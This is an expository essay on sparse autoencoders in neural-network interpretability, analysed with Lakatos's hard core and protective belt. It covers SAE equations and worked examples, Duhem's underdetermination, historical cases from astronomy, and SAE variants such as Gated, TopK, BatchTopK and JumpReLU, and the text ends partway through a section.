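# The Hard Core and Protective Belt of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Interpretability

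## Sparse autoencoders and Lakatos's account of research programmes

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for expressing data as sums of a few items from a large learned collection, the dictionary. In interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, researchers apply it to the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Their usual tool is a small second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They hope the dictionary items will match what the first network represents, such as the language of a passage. A person could then read the computation piece by piece, watch for particular items, and change the network's behaviour by changing those items.

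Work on SAEs grew quickly from 2022 to 2024 and was followed by a series of poor results on practical tasks. It is hard to say what those results count against, because every SAE experiment rests on many assumptions, and the approach could survive losing some of them much more easily than others. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a vocabulary for this kind of problem in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), which reprints an essay from 1970. He held that a research programme has a hard core of commitments, which its members shield from refutation, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails.

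### Activations, neurons, features and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the main activation at each layer has 2,304 entries. One can also picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Most discussions of SAEs use this geometric picture because the method works with directions in this space.

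In some parts of a network, each entry of an activation is the output of a single neuron. These entries are hard to interpret one at a time because, although some neurons stand for one thing, many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In the small language model studied in the paper, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a reader learns very little from knowing that it is active.

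Neurons may respond to seemingly arbitrary mixtures of features because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. If these directions don't align with individual neurons, each neuron responds to many features, and the mixture looks arbitrary only because we are examining neurons instead of feature directions.

The literature uses the word "feature" in two senses, which causes much confusion. Bricken and colleagues use it both for what the model represents and for the units of their trained SAE. As used here, a feature is a variable that the network itself represents, whether or not any method has found it. A latent is one unit of a trained SAE, and it may or may not match a feature. The researcher chooses the number of latents before training, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. In *Sanity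 Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) build the distinction into their notation, writing f for the direction of a true feature and d for the direction that an SAE learns. They describe the alignment of the two as a premise of the whole method. This premise can be doubted, but stating the doubt requires separate terms for features and latents.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

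An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a code z with one number for each latent, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation of the activation, written x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

| Symbol | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x | n numbers | the activation |
| z | m numbers | the code: how active each latent is |
| W_enc | m rows, n columns | encoder weights; row j gives the weights with which latent j adds up the entries of x |
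| b_enc | m numbers | encoder bias; a negative entry acts as a threshold |
| W_dec | n rows, m columns | decoder weights; column j is the direction of latent j |
| b_dec | n numbers | decoder bias, a fixed starting point for every reconstruction |
| x̂ | n numbers | the reconstruction of x |

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so each latent is either zero or positive. The second equation adds z_1 times d_1, z_2 times d_2 and so on to b_dec, where d_j is column j of W_dec. Together, these columns are the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which doesn't change what the encoder can compute, because a suitable b_enc has the same effect.

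Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the L1 norm of the code, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, multiplied by a positive number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. The researcher would prefer to minimize L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes in whole steps and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The loss therefore uses L1 as a substitute, though several later designs enforce sparsity by other means.

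Without the penalty, an autoencoder with twice as many latents as dimensions could learn to use one latent for the positive part of each entry of x and another for the negative part. It would reconstruct x perfectly, but its latents would only reproduce the original neurons. Bricken and colleagues also define each direction as having length 1, since otherwise training could halve every entry of z, double every column of W_dec, and cut the penalty without making the code any sparser.

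SAEs normally have many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They did most of their detailed work on an SAE with 4,096 latents. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents, 32 per dimension, and aimed for 80 to 320 active latents per token.

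A case with two dimensions and three latents can be worked by hand. The latents have unit directions d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.6, 0.8) and d_3 = (−0.6, −0.8), which are also the rows of W_enc. Every entry of b_enc is −0.2, b_dec is zero, and λ is 0.1. The activation is x = (−2.8, 4.4).

1. Multiply each row of W_enc by x. Latent 1 gets −2.8, latent 2 gets 1.68 + 3.52 = 5.2, and latent 3 gets 1.68 − 3.52 = −1.84.
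2. Add the bias of −0.2 to each: −3.0, 5.0 and −2.04.
3. Apply ReLU. The code is z = (0, 5, 0), with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 5.
4. Decode: 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4).
5. Compute the loss. The reconstruction is off by 0.2 in one entry and 0.4 in the other, so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the total is 0.7.

With three latents in a plane, infinitely many codes decode to (−3, 4), including (6, 10, 5). They all have the same reconstruction error but can differ in their L1 penalty. The code (6, 10, 5) has an L1 norm of 21 and a total loss of 2.3, compared with 0.7 for the code with a single active latent. This arithmetic doesn't explain why a code with a low penalty should also be the one the network uses, which is a much harder question.

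The same toy example shows a weakness of the encoder. The vector x = (−1, 4) is exactly 2 × d_1 + 5 × d_2, so the code (2, 5, 0) would reconstruct it perfectly. The encoder instead returns (0, 3.6, 0), because d_1 and d_2 point partly against each other and the larger contribution of d_2 outweighs that of d_1. Classical dictionary learning avoids this by searching for a good code separately for each data point. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods but preferred the simpler encoder because it can handle billions of activations and is about as powerful as a layer of the network under study. They worried that a stronger search might find features that the network itself cannot read from the activation.

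SAEs are trained without labels, unlike dense probes, the tool researchers most often compare them with. A dense probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, and it is called dense because it can use every entry of the activation x. To build one for French, a researcher collects passages marked as French or not French, records the activation for each, and fits n weights w and a constant c so that w·x + c is positive for the French passages and negative for the rest. An SAE might find concepts that nobody thought to label, which a dense probe cannot do. For a concept that does have labels, though, the probe is the usual baseline because it is simple and takes little compute. If an SAE has isolated French in a handful of latents, a classifier that uses only those latents should do about as well as the probe.

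Sparse dictionary learning dates back to at least 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse code for patches of natural photographs and obtained small, oriented edge detectors that resembled the response patterns of cells in the visual cortex. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks trained on sparse data can store more features than they have dimensions, and they suggested dictionary learning as one way to recover those features. Lee Sharkey and colleagues followed up that year by training SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and, independently, Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to small language models and reported latents for things like DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3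 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

### Duhem on failed predictions

Lakatos's scheme answers a logical difficulty that the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem had set out early in the twentieth century. A hypothesis alone seldom predicts anything. As Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist who derives a prediction uses the hypothesis under test together with a whole group of other theories, including those that explain how the instruments work. Write H for the hypothesis, A_1 to A_k for the rest, and O for the predicted observation. The test then has this form:

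If H and A_1 and … and A_k, then O.

O does not happen.

Therefore at least one of H, A_1, …, A_k is false.

Logic alone does not show which assumption a failed prediction refutes. Duhem's example is an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarised light. Franz Neumann had proposed that this light vibrates parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam and its reflection from a plate of glass should produce bands of light and dark parallel to the surface. He found no such bands and declared Neumann wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that if brightness instead measures the average potential energy, Neumann's proposal is consistent with the experiment.

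Duhem confined his claim to physics. Later philosophers have mostly taken it to hold in every field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, and interpretability is a good example. Suppose a classifier built on SAE latents does worse than a dense probe at detecting some concept. The prediction that it would do well assumed that the network represents the concept as a feature, that this feature lies along a direction, and that the SAE recovered it. It also assumed that the dictionary was large enough, that the training text contained enough examples, that the researcher had picked a sensible layer, and that the labels were sound. The failure alone shows that at least one of these assumptions is false but not which one, so a critic can deny that the network represents the concept as a feature, while a defender can blame the size of the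 dictionary.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without dissecting him, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each piece. SAE researchers are sometimes closer to the watchmaker. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding known features along known directions. In that setting the assumptions about how features combine are true by construction, so if an SAE misses the features, the fault must lie with the SAE or the way it learned. Applying the result to real activations requires a new assumption, that they resemble the artificial ones.

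### Hard core, protective belt and the two heuristics

Scientists follow a pattern in deciding which assumption to reject when a prediction fails, and Lakatos wanted to describe that pattern without concluding that it is irrational. His main example is Newtonian astronomy. Its hard core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Its protective belt contains everything else an astronomer needs to predict where a planet will appear, including the number, positions and masses of the bodies, how the atmosphere bends light, and how the telescope behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out that the four laws alone don't predict what anyone will see in the night sky.

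The negative heuristic is the rule that, when the core and belt together yield a false prediction, members of the programme must keep the core and look for the error in the belt. Lakatos put "irrefutable" in quotation marks when he applied it to the core, because its protection comes from the members' decision rather than from logic or proof. He thought they could reverse that decision, and might have to abandon the core once the programme stopped anticipating new facts.

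The positive heuristic helps scientists decide what to do next, rather than only where not to look. It is a partly worked-out set of hints on how to develop the belt. Lakatos illustrates it with the order in which Newton built his models. Newton began with one point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. A fixed sun contradicts his own third law, so he let both bodies circle their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, ignoring their pull on one another, turned the points into balls, set the balls spinning and wobbling, and finally let the planets attract each other. He took the early steps without being forced to by awkward observations, because he knew that each model was false and had a fair idea of what the next should look like.

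The positive heuristic also explains why astronomers who found a planet out of place looked for another planet. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path calculated from Newton's laws. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and gave up the assumption that the solar system had seven planets. They worked out where an eighth would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated.

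Mercury seemed to pose the same problem. Its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts from one orbit to the next by more than the known planets can account for. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen body, this time between Mercury and the Sun, and soon named it Vulcan. An amateur astronomer reported seeing it, and other reports followed, but decades of searching never confirmed that it existed. Mercury's motion had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Newton's law of gravitation, which meant that the error had been in the hard core.

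Le Verrier reasoned the same way in both cases. He changed an assumption in the protective belt and said where to look, so the second attempt was no more stubborn than the first. Nobody could have told in advance, from the logic alone, which repair would succeed. The discovery of Neptune was a triumph for Newton's theory, which later turned out to be false, so a successful repair to the belt is weaker evidence for the core than it feels at the time.

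The failure to find Vulcan did not force anyone to give up Newton's theory either. Lakatos imagines an astronomer who sees a small planet stray from the orbit the theory predicts. The astronomer proposes a second planet to explain it. When telescopes find nothing, he proposes that a cloud of dust hides the second planet, and when a satellite finds no dust, he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. He can always protect the theory by adding another hypothesis. Lakatos observes that Mercury's orbit was for decades one unsolved difficulty among many, and that people came to call it a refutation of Newton only after Einstein's theory had explained it better.

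If a programme can keep its core whatever the results, it is unclear how it can be tested. Lakatos answered that each change to the belt should predict something new, and that at least occasionally one of those predictions should come true. He called a programme that meets this condition progressive and one that does not degenerating. The prediction of Neptune meets it, and even the prediction of Vulcan was a definite claim that astronomers could check. His example of a repair that does not meet it came from Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. When the theory's formula for the spectra of two-atom molecules failed, Bohr's followers replaced the term m² with m(m + 1), and the only argument for the new formula was that it fitted the measurements. Whether a programme is progressing can only be judged over a long stretch of its history. The distinction between core and belt can also be applied to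 a single failed prediction, by asking which of the assumptions behind it the programme could drop without giving up its core.

Identifying a programme's hard core is usually more difficult than Newton's case makes it look. Lakatos remarked that a hard core takes shape slowly, through a long preliminary period of trial and error. SAE research is young, and the claims in its early papers are more tentative than their reputation suggests. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. Their evidence that similar latents appear in different models inclined them towards the first view, but they remained agnostic in the paper.

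## How to tell a core commitment from a revisable choice

No SAE researcher has published a list of hard-core commitments, so anyone who applies Lakatos's distinction to the field has to argue for a classification. Most of the argument comes from three tests. A claim passes the premise test if the founding papers give it as a reason for using the method. It passes the retention test if researchers kept it, and changed something else, when results went wrong. It passes the rationale test if the method would lose its point if the claim were false.

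Each test has a weakness. Researchers sometimes state a premise and then never rely on it. They may keep a component for years only because it is easy to keep. And whether a method is worth using depends on what someone wants from it. The tests are more reliable together, and a claim that passes all of them is about as close to a hard-core commitment as a programme this young can have.

### The founders' premises

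The fullest early statement of the premises comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They divided what they called the linear representation hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation in terms of features, and that the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others. Linearity means that each feature has a direction and that the activation is a weighted sum of these directions:

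x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + …

Here f_i is the direction of feature i, and a_i is how strongly the feature is present. Only this last step is linear; the features are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the text.

Elhage and colleagues considered decomposability the most important property because nobody can hold a whole network in mind at once, so people have to reason about it in parts. Their main argument for linearity was that it makes features easy for the next layer to use. A typical layer multiplies its input by weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, so a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. Features stored in other ways would take more layers to read.

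The superposition explanation for polysemantic neurons relies on a further assumption, that features are sparse. Most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, for example, and most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head. Features that are rarely present rarely interfere with each other, so a network can give them overlapping directions. Sparsity here is an assumption about the world, and it does not by itself imply that a method that looks for sparse codes will find the features.

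Bricken and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if a network stores many sparse features in superposition, a good decomposition should have more directions than the layer has neurons and should use only a few of them at a time. An SAE is built to have both properties. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is the most explicit about this reasoning. It bases its approach to Claude 3 Sonnet on the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, and describes dictionary learning as the natural method for anyone who believes both.

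None of these researchers treated the premises as beyond doubt. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) introduced superposition as one hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. Templeton and colleagues called features and superposition a useful theory that "still isn't that tested". Elhage and colleagues did not settle on a definition of a feature. Their working definition was a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular. They cited Lakatos for his work on how mathematicians revise their definitions, not for his account of hard cores.

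### Two claims about sparsity

The founders also hoped that sparsity would lead to monosemantic latents. This hope combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. Recovery is the claim that an SAE's latents match the network's own features, and monosemanticity is the claim that each latent has one meaning a person can understand in isolation.

An SAE could achieve recovery without monosemanticity. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as properties that humans understand, citing AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold might learn a feature for some chemical structure that matters for folding but that no chemist yet recognises. An SAE that isolated this feature would have recovered it, but its users could not interpret the latent.

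Conversely, a latent can be easy to read without matching any of the network's features. When Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with few latents, they found some that seemed to fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. They doubted that the network had a feature for this, since a network can learn what usually follows a given token without using the layer they were studying. In larger dictionaries, they found many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with different effects on the network's predictions, and concluded that the small dictionary had merged many features into one latent.

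If people can describe what a latent responds to, that directly supports the claim that the latent is monosemantic. It supports the claim that the dictionary has recovered the network's own features only if we also assume that latents people can describe are likely to be those features.

### The tests applied

The clearest case of researchers keeping a core commitment despite apparent counterevidence concerns the idea that networks represent features linearly. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear classifiers for whether a square held a black or a white piece worked poorly, which suggested that the network did not represent the board as directions in its activations. Neel Nanda later found that linear classifiers worked well when they instead distinguished the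 pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. Bricken and colleagues considered the counterexample resolved.

This repair resembles the discovery of Neptune. Nanda kept linearity, changed an assumption about which features the network had, and could check the new assumption against the activations. But researchers can make the same move after any failure because, as Elhage and colleagues noted, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. If researchers can choose the features freely and never have to check their choice, they can protect linearity indefinitely.

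Researchers have kept the superposition hypothesis while revising its details. Bricken and colleagues had expected feature directions to repel one another and spread out roughly evenly, as they did in the toy networks of 2022. Instead, they found clusters of latents with similar directions and similar effects on the output. They dropped the expectation of even spacing but became more confident that some version of superposition was true.

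The rationale test gives a less definite result for superposition than for linearity. If no layer represented more features than it has dimensions, the features could still lie along directions that match no single neuron. Researchers would then have to find those directions, but a dictionary no larger than the layer might be enough. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning of this kind to a language model in 2021. Without superposition, researchers would lose their reason for using very large dictionaries but keep some reason for dictionary learning.

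The best evidence of retention for monosemanticity is an experiment that Templeton and colleagues mention only in passing. They replaced the usual penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for large values. The new SAEs did better on the standard numerical measures, but their latents were harder to interpret, for reasons the team could not identify. The team counted the attempt as a failure because they put interpretability ahead of the measures. This fits their view that the training objective was "only a proxy" for interpretability.

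Recovery is harder to classify as core or revisable because Bricken and colleagues treated it as a conjecture, not a premise. They proposed that an idealised set of "true features" exists, that dictionary learning would return this set if the dictionary's size were unlimited, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser view of it. This let them keep a form of recovery even though dictionaries of different sizes contain different latents. They also allowed that the question of how many features a network has might not have a definite answer.

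How much the programme needs recovery depends on its purpose. Elhage and colleagues wanted eventually to list every feature in a network, so that a safety researcher could show, for instance, that no feature connected with deception takes part in certain computations. An incomplete list cannot support such a claim, so this purpose requires nearly total recovery. Templeton and colleagues also described a more modest use, in which a researcher searches the millions of latents from one training run with a few prompts and may find something unexpected, such as a latent for internal conflict that was active when the model gave an untruthful answer. An SAE that recovered only some features would be good enough for that. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their own dictionaries were orders of magnitude short of complete.

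| Claim or choice | Stated as a premise? | Kept when results went wrong? | Reason to train an SAE without it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear features (addition) | Yes | Yes | Very little, since the decoder can only add directions | Core |
| Superposition | Yes | Yes, with a new picture of how directions cluster | Some, but with smaller dictionaries | Core, less firmly |
| Sparsity leads to recovery | Only as a conjecture | Yes, in a weaker form | Little for explaining a network, some for exploring it | Core for explanation |
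| Sparsity leads to monosemanticity | As a goal and a main result | Yes | Little, if people are to read the latents | Core |
| L1 penalty | No | No | Yes, with another way of enforcing sparsity | Belt |
| Dictionary size | No | No | Yes | Belt |
| Layer | No | No | Yes | Belt |
| Training data | No | No | Yes | Belt |

The entry for linear features includes the claim that features combine by addition, but not the separate claim that each feature occupies a single direction. Bricken and colleagues already doubted the second claim, and Olah (2024), in *What is a Linear Representation?*, treated it as the less essential of the two.

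The last four rows are easy to classify as revisable because the founders treated them that way. Templeton and colleagues wrote that a different penalty or objective might work better. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the same model, chose the middle layer because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there, and listed their text-only training data among the "superficial" limitations of the work. But the choice of layer rests on a deeper assumption that one layer can contain a whole feature. Templeton and colleagues suspected that networks spread some features across several layers, and they considered this a fundamental problem.

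The table describes sparse dictionary learning as its own programme, but in the wider project of dealing with superposition, even the dictionary was optional. Elhage and colleagues listed three strategies: build networks without superposition, find the feature directions after training, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues pursued the second after experiments persuaded them that the first would not work.

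### Contradicting and undercutting a commitment

A result contradicts a commitment if they cannot both be true. It undercuts the commitment if it only removes a reason to believe it. The epistemologist John Pollock illustrated undercutting with an object that looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. Someone who then learns that a red lamp is shining on the object loses this reason, because it would look red even if it weren't. The object may still be red.

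The experiments that turned Bricken and colleagues against building networks without superposition are a good example. They trained networks in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, and found that neurons were still polysemantic. They explained why with a small calculation involving a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each determines a different next token.

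1. Suppose the neuron fires only for A. The network predicts perfectly on a quarter of inputs and has to guess among three tokens on the rest. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
2. Suppose the neuron fires for both A and B. The network always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training favours the lower loss and therefore the polysemantic neuron, although the layer has no superposition at all.

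This result weakens one argument for superposition, because polysemantic neurons, which superposition was supposed to explain, now have a second possible cause. It does not contradict superposition, since ordinary language models may well have superposition too. Bricken and colleagues had other reasons to believe in superposition, including the number of interpretable latents they found, so their confidence did not have to fall much.

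The claim that SAEs recover a network's features can lose support in the same way. If a dictionary of random directions scored as well as a trained SAE on some measure of readability, the trained SAE might still have found the network's features, but its score would no longer be evidence that it had.

Results contradict a single commitment less often than it seems because, as Duhem argued, an experiment tests several assumptions together. A result contradicts one commitment on its own only if the others are secure, as they can be when researchers build artificial activations from known features. Whether a result contradicts a commitment also depends on how broad the commitment is. A single artificial case in which an SAE misses the features contradicts the claim that sparse training always recovers them, but not the claim that SAEs recover many of the features in language models.

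### Features as the basic units of a network

Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, used the ideas of another philosopher, Thomas Kuhn, to look for the field's assumptions. Kuhn held that scientists work within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. Results that the paradigm cannot explain, called anomalies, accumulate until the field enters a crisis, and a new paradigm may then replace the old one. Sharkey, who had been among the first to train SAEs for interpretability, argued that mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of mind through networks of simple units. Within that paradigm he distinguished smaller ones, which he called waves.

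In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for meaning mainly in individual neurons. The main anomaly was that many neurons were polysemantic. In the second wave, which began in 2022, researchers attributed polysemanticity to superposition and tried to resolve it with sparse dictionary learning. By 2025, Sharkey thought this wave had entered its own crisis. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature or could explain why features are arranged geometrically as they are. Small dictionaries missed features, while the latents in large ones could be broken down further. Attempts to use latents for practical tasks had given mixed results.

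Kuhn's notion of an anomaly is too broad for the table. One of Sharkey's examples is shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make latents less active than they should be. Researchers responded by designing other penalties and activation functions, so shrinkage was a problem in the protective belt. The lack of a definition of a feature is a different kind of problem, because no new penalty would supply one.

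Sharkey also identified an assumption deeper than any in the table, that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. Researchers stated it explicitly near the end of the first wave and kept it in the second, when they switched from neurons to directions. It does well on all three tests. Bricken and colleagues described their first task as identifying the correct components of a network, and went straight to decomposing activations. A researcher who thought the basic components were something other than features would have much less reason to start that way.

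Parameter decomposition, an approach that Sharkey and others have been developing, rejects this assumption. The method splits up the network's parameters, the fixed numbers it learned in training, instead of the activations it computes for a particular text. It writes the full list of parameters as a sum of components and looks for a set that meets three conditions:

- The components add up exactly to the original parameters.
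- As few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.
- Each involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Sharkey calls such components mechanisms. Removing a mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue should make no difference on inputs where the network does not use that fact. On this view, a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so computations are more basic than representations.

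Sharkey argued that, in theory, this would resolve many of the anomalies. For example, components that add up to the whole network cannot leave out a mechanism, whereas an SAE can leave out part of an activation. This doesn't guarantee that the components can be understood, because one large component that nobody understands would also add up to the whole network. Sharkey presented these as early ideas and acknowledged that the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show that the ideas worked in practice.

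The commitments in the table could all be true even if mechanisms are more basic than features. Features could depend on mechanisms and still be real, linear and recoverable, just as temperature is a real property of a gas although the motion of molecules is more fundamental. Sharkey's proposal would weaken the case for starting with activations, but only evidence about the activations themselves could contradict the claim that features are linear or that they can be recovered.

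### Objections from Musgrave and Laudan

Lakatos thought that scientists protect a hard core by decision. In *Method or Madness?*, Alan Musgrave (1976) objected that this is poor history, even for Newtonian mechanics. Not all Newtonians treated the laws as irrefutable. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law of gravitation, because the Moon's orbit was turning about twice as fast as he had calculated from Newton's law. He withdrew the proposal two years later because a more careful calculation from the original law gave the right answer.

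Like Clairaut, SAE researchers have been willing to question core claims, so "core" in the table can't mean that they refuse to doubt a claim. Musgrave's objection also weakens the retention test, because researchers who keep a claim may be shielding it or may have good evidence for it, as Nanda did with Othello. The rationale test is more secure because it depends on what the method requires rather than on anyone's decisions.

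Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists treat some elements of a research tradition as untouchable at any given time, but that these elements change over time. He pointed out that eighteenth-century Newtonians regarded absolute space and time as essential, while their successors by the middle of the nineteenth century did not. The table describes the programme between 2022 and the middle of 2024, and if Laudan is right, a table for 2026 might differ.

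Laudan's view also makes it easy to cheat, because a defender can answer any result that contradicts a core commitment by announcing that the programme no longer includes it. One safeguard is to classify each claim by what researchers wrote before the contradicting result appeared. By this test, the claim that each feature has a single direction is revisable, since Elhage and colleagues discussed multidimensional features in 2022 and Bricken and colleagues thought them possible in 2023, before the best-known examples in language models appeared. A defender who dropped addition or monosemanticity after a failure would have no such record to cite.

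## The revisable choices: penalty, dictionary size, layer and training data

The L1 penalty shrinks active latents, which was the most obvious fault among the choices in the protective belt. By the end of 2024, researchers had at least four replacements for the penalty.

### Shrinkage under the L1 penalty

One latent is enough to show why shrinkage happens. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength a, and the SAE has learned its direction perfectly. If the latent takes the value z, the loss is

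loss = (a − z)² + λz

and it is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With a = 5 and λ = 2, the correct value, z = 5, has a loss of 10, while z = 4 has a loss of 1 + 8 = 9, so training favours values below 5. The penalty subtracts the same amount whatever the feature's strength, which means that weak features suffer most. A strength of 1.5 comes out as 0.5, and a strength of 0.8 disappears. A smaller λ reduces the error but leaves more latents active.

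Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey proposed repairing SAEs after training by fine-tuning a scaling factor for each latent. Anthropic's interpretability team instead changed the penalty, multiplying each latent's activity by the length of its decoder direction so that they no longer had to fix every length at 1 (*Circuits Updates*, 2024). They thought this was the most important improvement to their training since 2023, but still listed shrinkage as a problem to work on.

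Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the problem to the encoder's two jobs. It determines which latents are active and how strongly. The penalty is useful for the first job and harmful for the second, so their Gated SAE separates them:

1. A gate multiplies the activation by the encoder weights and adds a bias. A latent is on if the result is positive and off otherwise.
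2. A second calculation uses the same encoder directions, with its own scale and bias, to estimate how strong each latent should be.
3. The code contains the estimated strength wherever the gate is on, and zero elsewhere.
4. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive results from the gate.
5. An on/off switch gives gradient descent nothing to work with, so an extra loss term trains the gate by requiring its positive results to reconstruct the activation too, through a frozen copy of the decoder.

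The extra term makes each training step take about 50% more compute. To compensate, the team compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs whose dictionaries were 50% larger. The Gated SAEs still reconstructed activations better at every level of sparsity, and at many places in the models they needed only half as many active latents for the same reconstruction quality. The Gated SAEs' reconstructions showed no shrinkage. Human raters found their latents about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs, with an average difference of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2.

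A follow-up experiment suggests that shrinkage was only part of the damage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and learned new scales and biases for its latents. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement. Most of that improvement apparently came from learning better directions.

### Sparsity by counting and by threshold

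Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE, which adapts a design from 2013, computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The main training loss is just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets L0 directly instead of trying values of λ until one gives a suitable L0. To check for shrinkage, they froze the decoder and the selection of active latents, then searched for strengths that would reconstruct the activation better. The better strengths were larger on average for ReLU SAEs, as expected if the penalty had shrunk the original ones, but not for TopK SAEs.

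TopK assigns exactly k latents to every token, regardless of the token's complexity. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead kept the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. This makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in the batch, so after training they replaced the rule with a fixed threshold. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK.

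A JumpReLU SAE uses thresholds from the start, with a separate one for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it stay as they are. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained these SAEs with a penalty on L0 itself instead of L1. L0 changes in whole steps on any single activation, but the average loss over many activations changes smoothly as a threshold θ moves, because a few values always lie close enough to the threshold to cross it:

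rate of change of the average loss = (c − λ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) measures how often the latent's value falls right at the threshold, and c is the average rise in reconstruction error when the latent switches off at that point. If c is less than λ, switching the latent off reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error, so training raises the threshold; if c is greater than λ, training lowers it. The method estimates both p(θ) and c from values in a narrow window around θ.

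To see how the rules differ, suppose that before any of them applies, four latents have the values 5.2, 3.1, 1.8 and 0.4 on token A, and 2.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on token B. The researcher wants an average of two active latents per token.

| Rule | Code for token A | Code for token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.2, 3.1, 1.8, 0.4 | 2.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
| ReLU with every bias lowered by 1 | 4.2, 2.1, 0.8, 0 | 1.6, 0, 0, 0 |
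| TopK with k = 2 | 5.2, 3.1, 0, 0 | 2.6, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK with k = 2 | 5.2, 3.1, 1.8, 0 | 2.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 | 5.2, 3.1, 1.8, 0 | 2.6, 0, 0, 0 |

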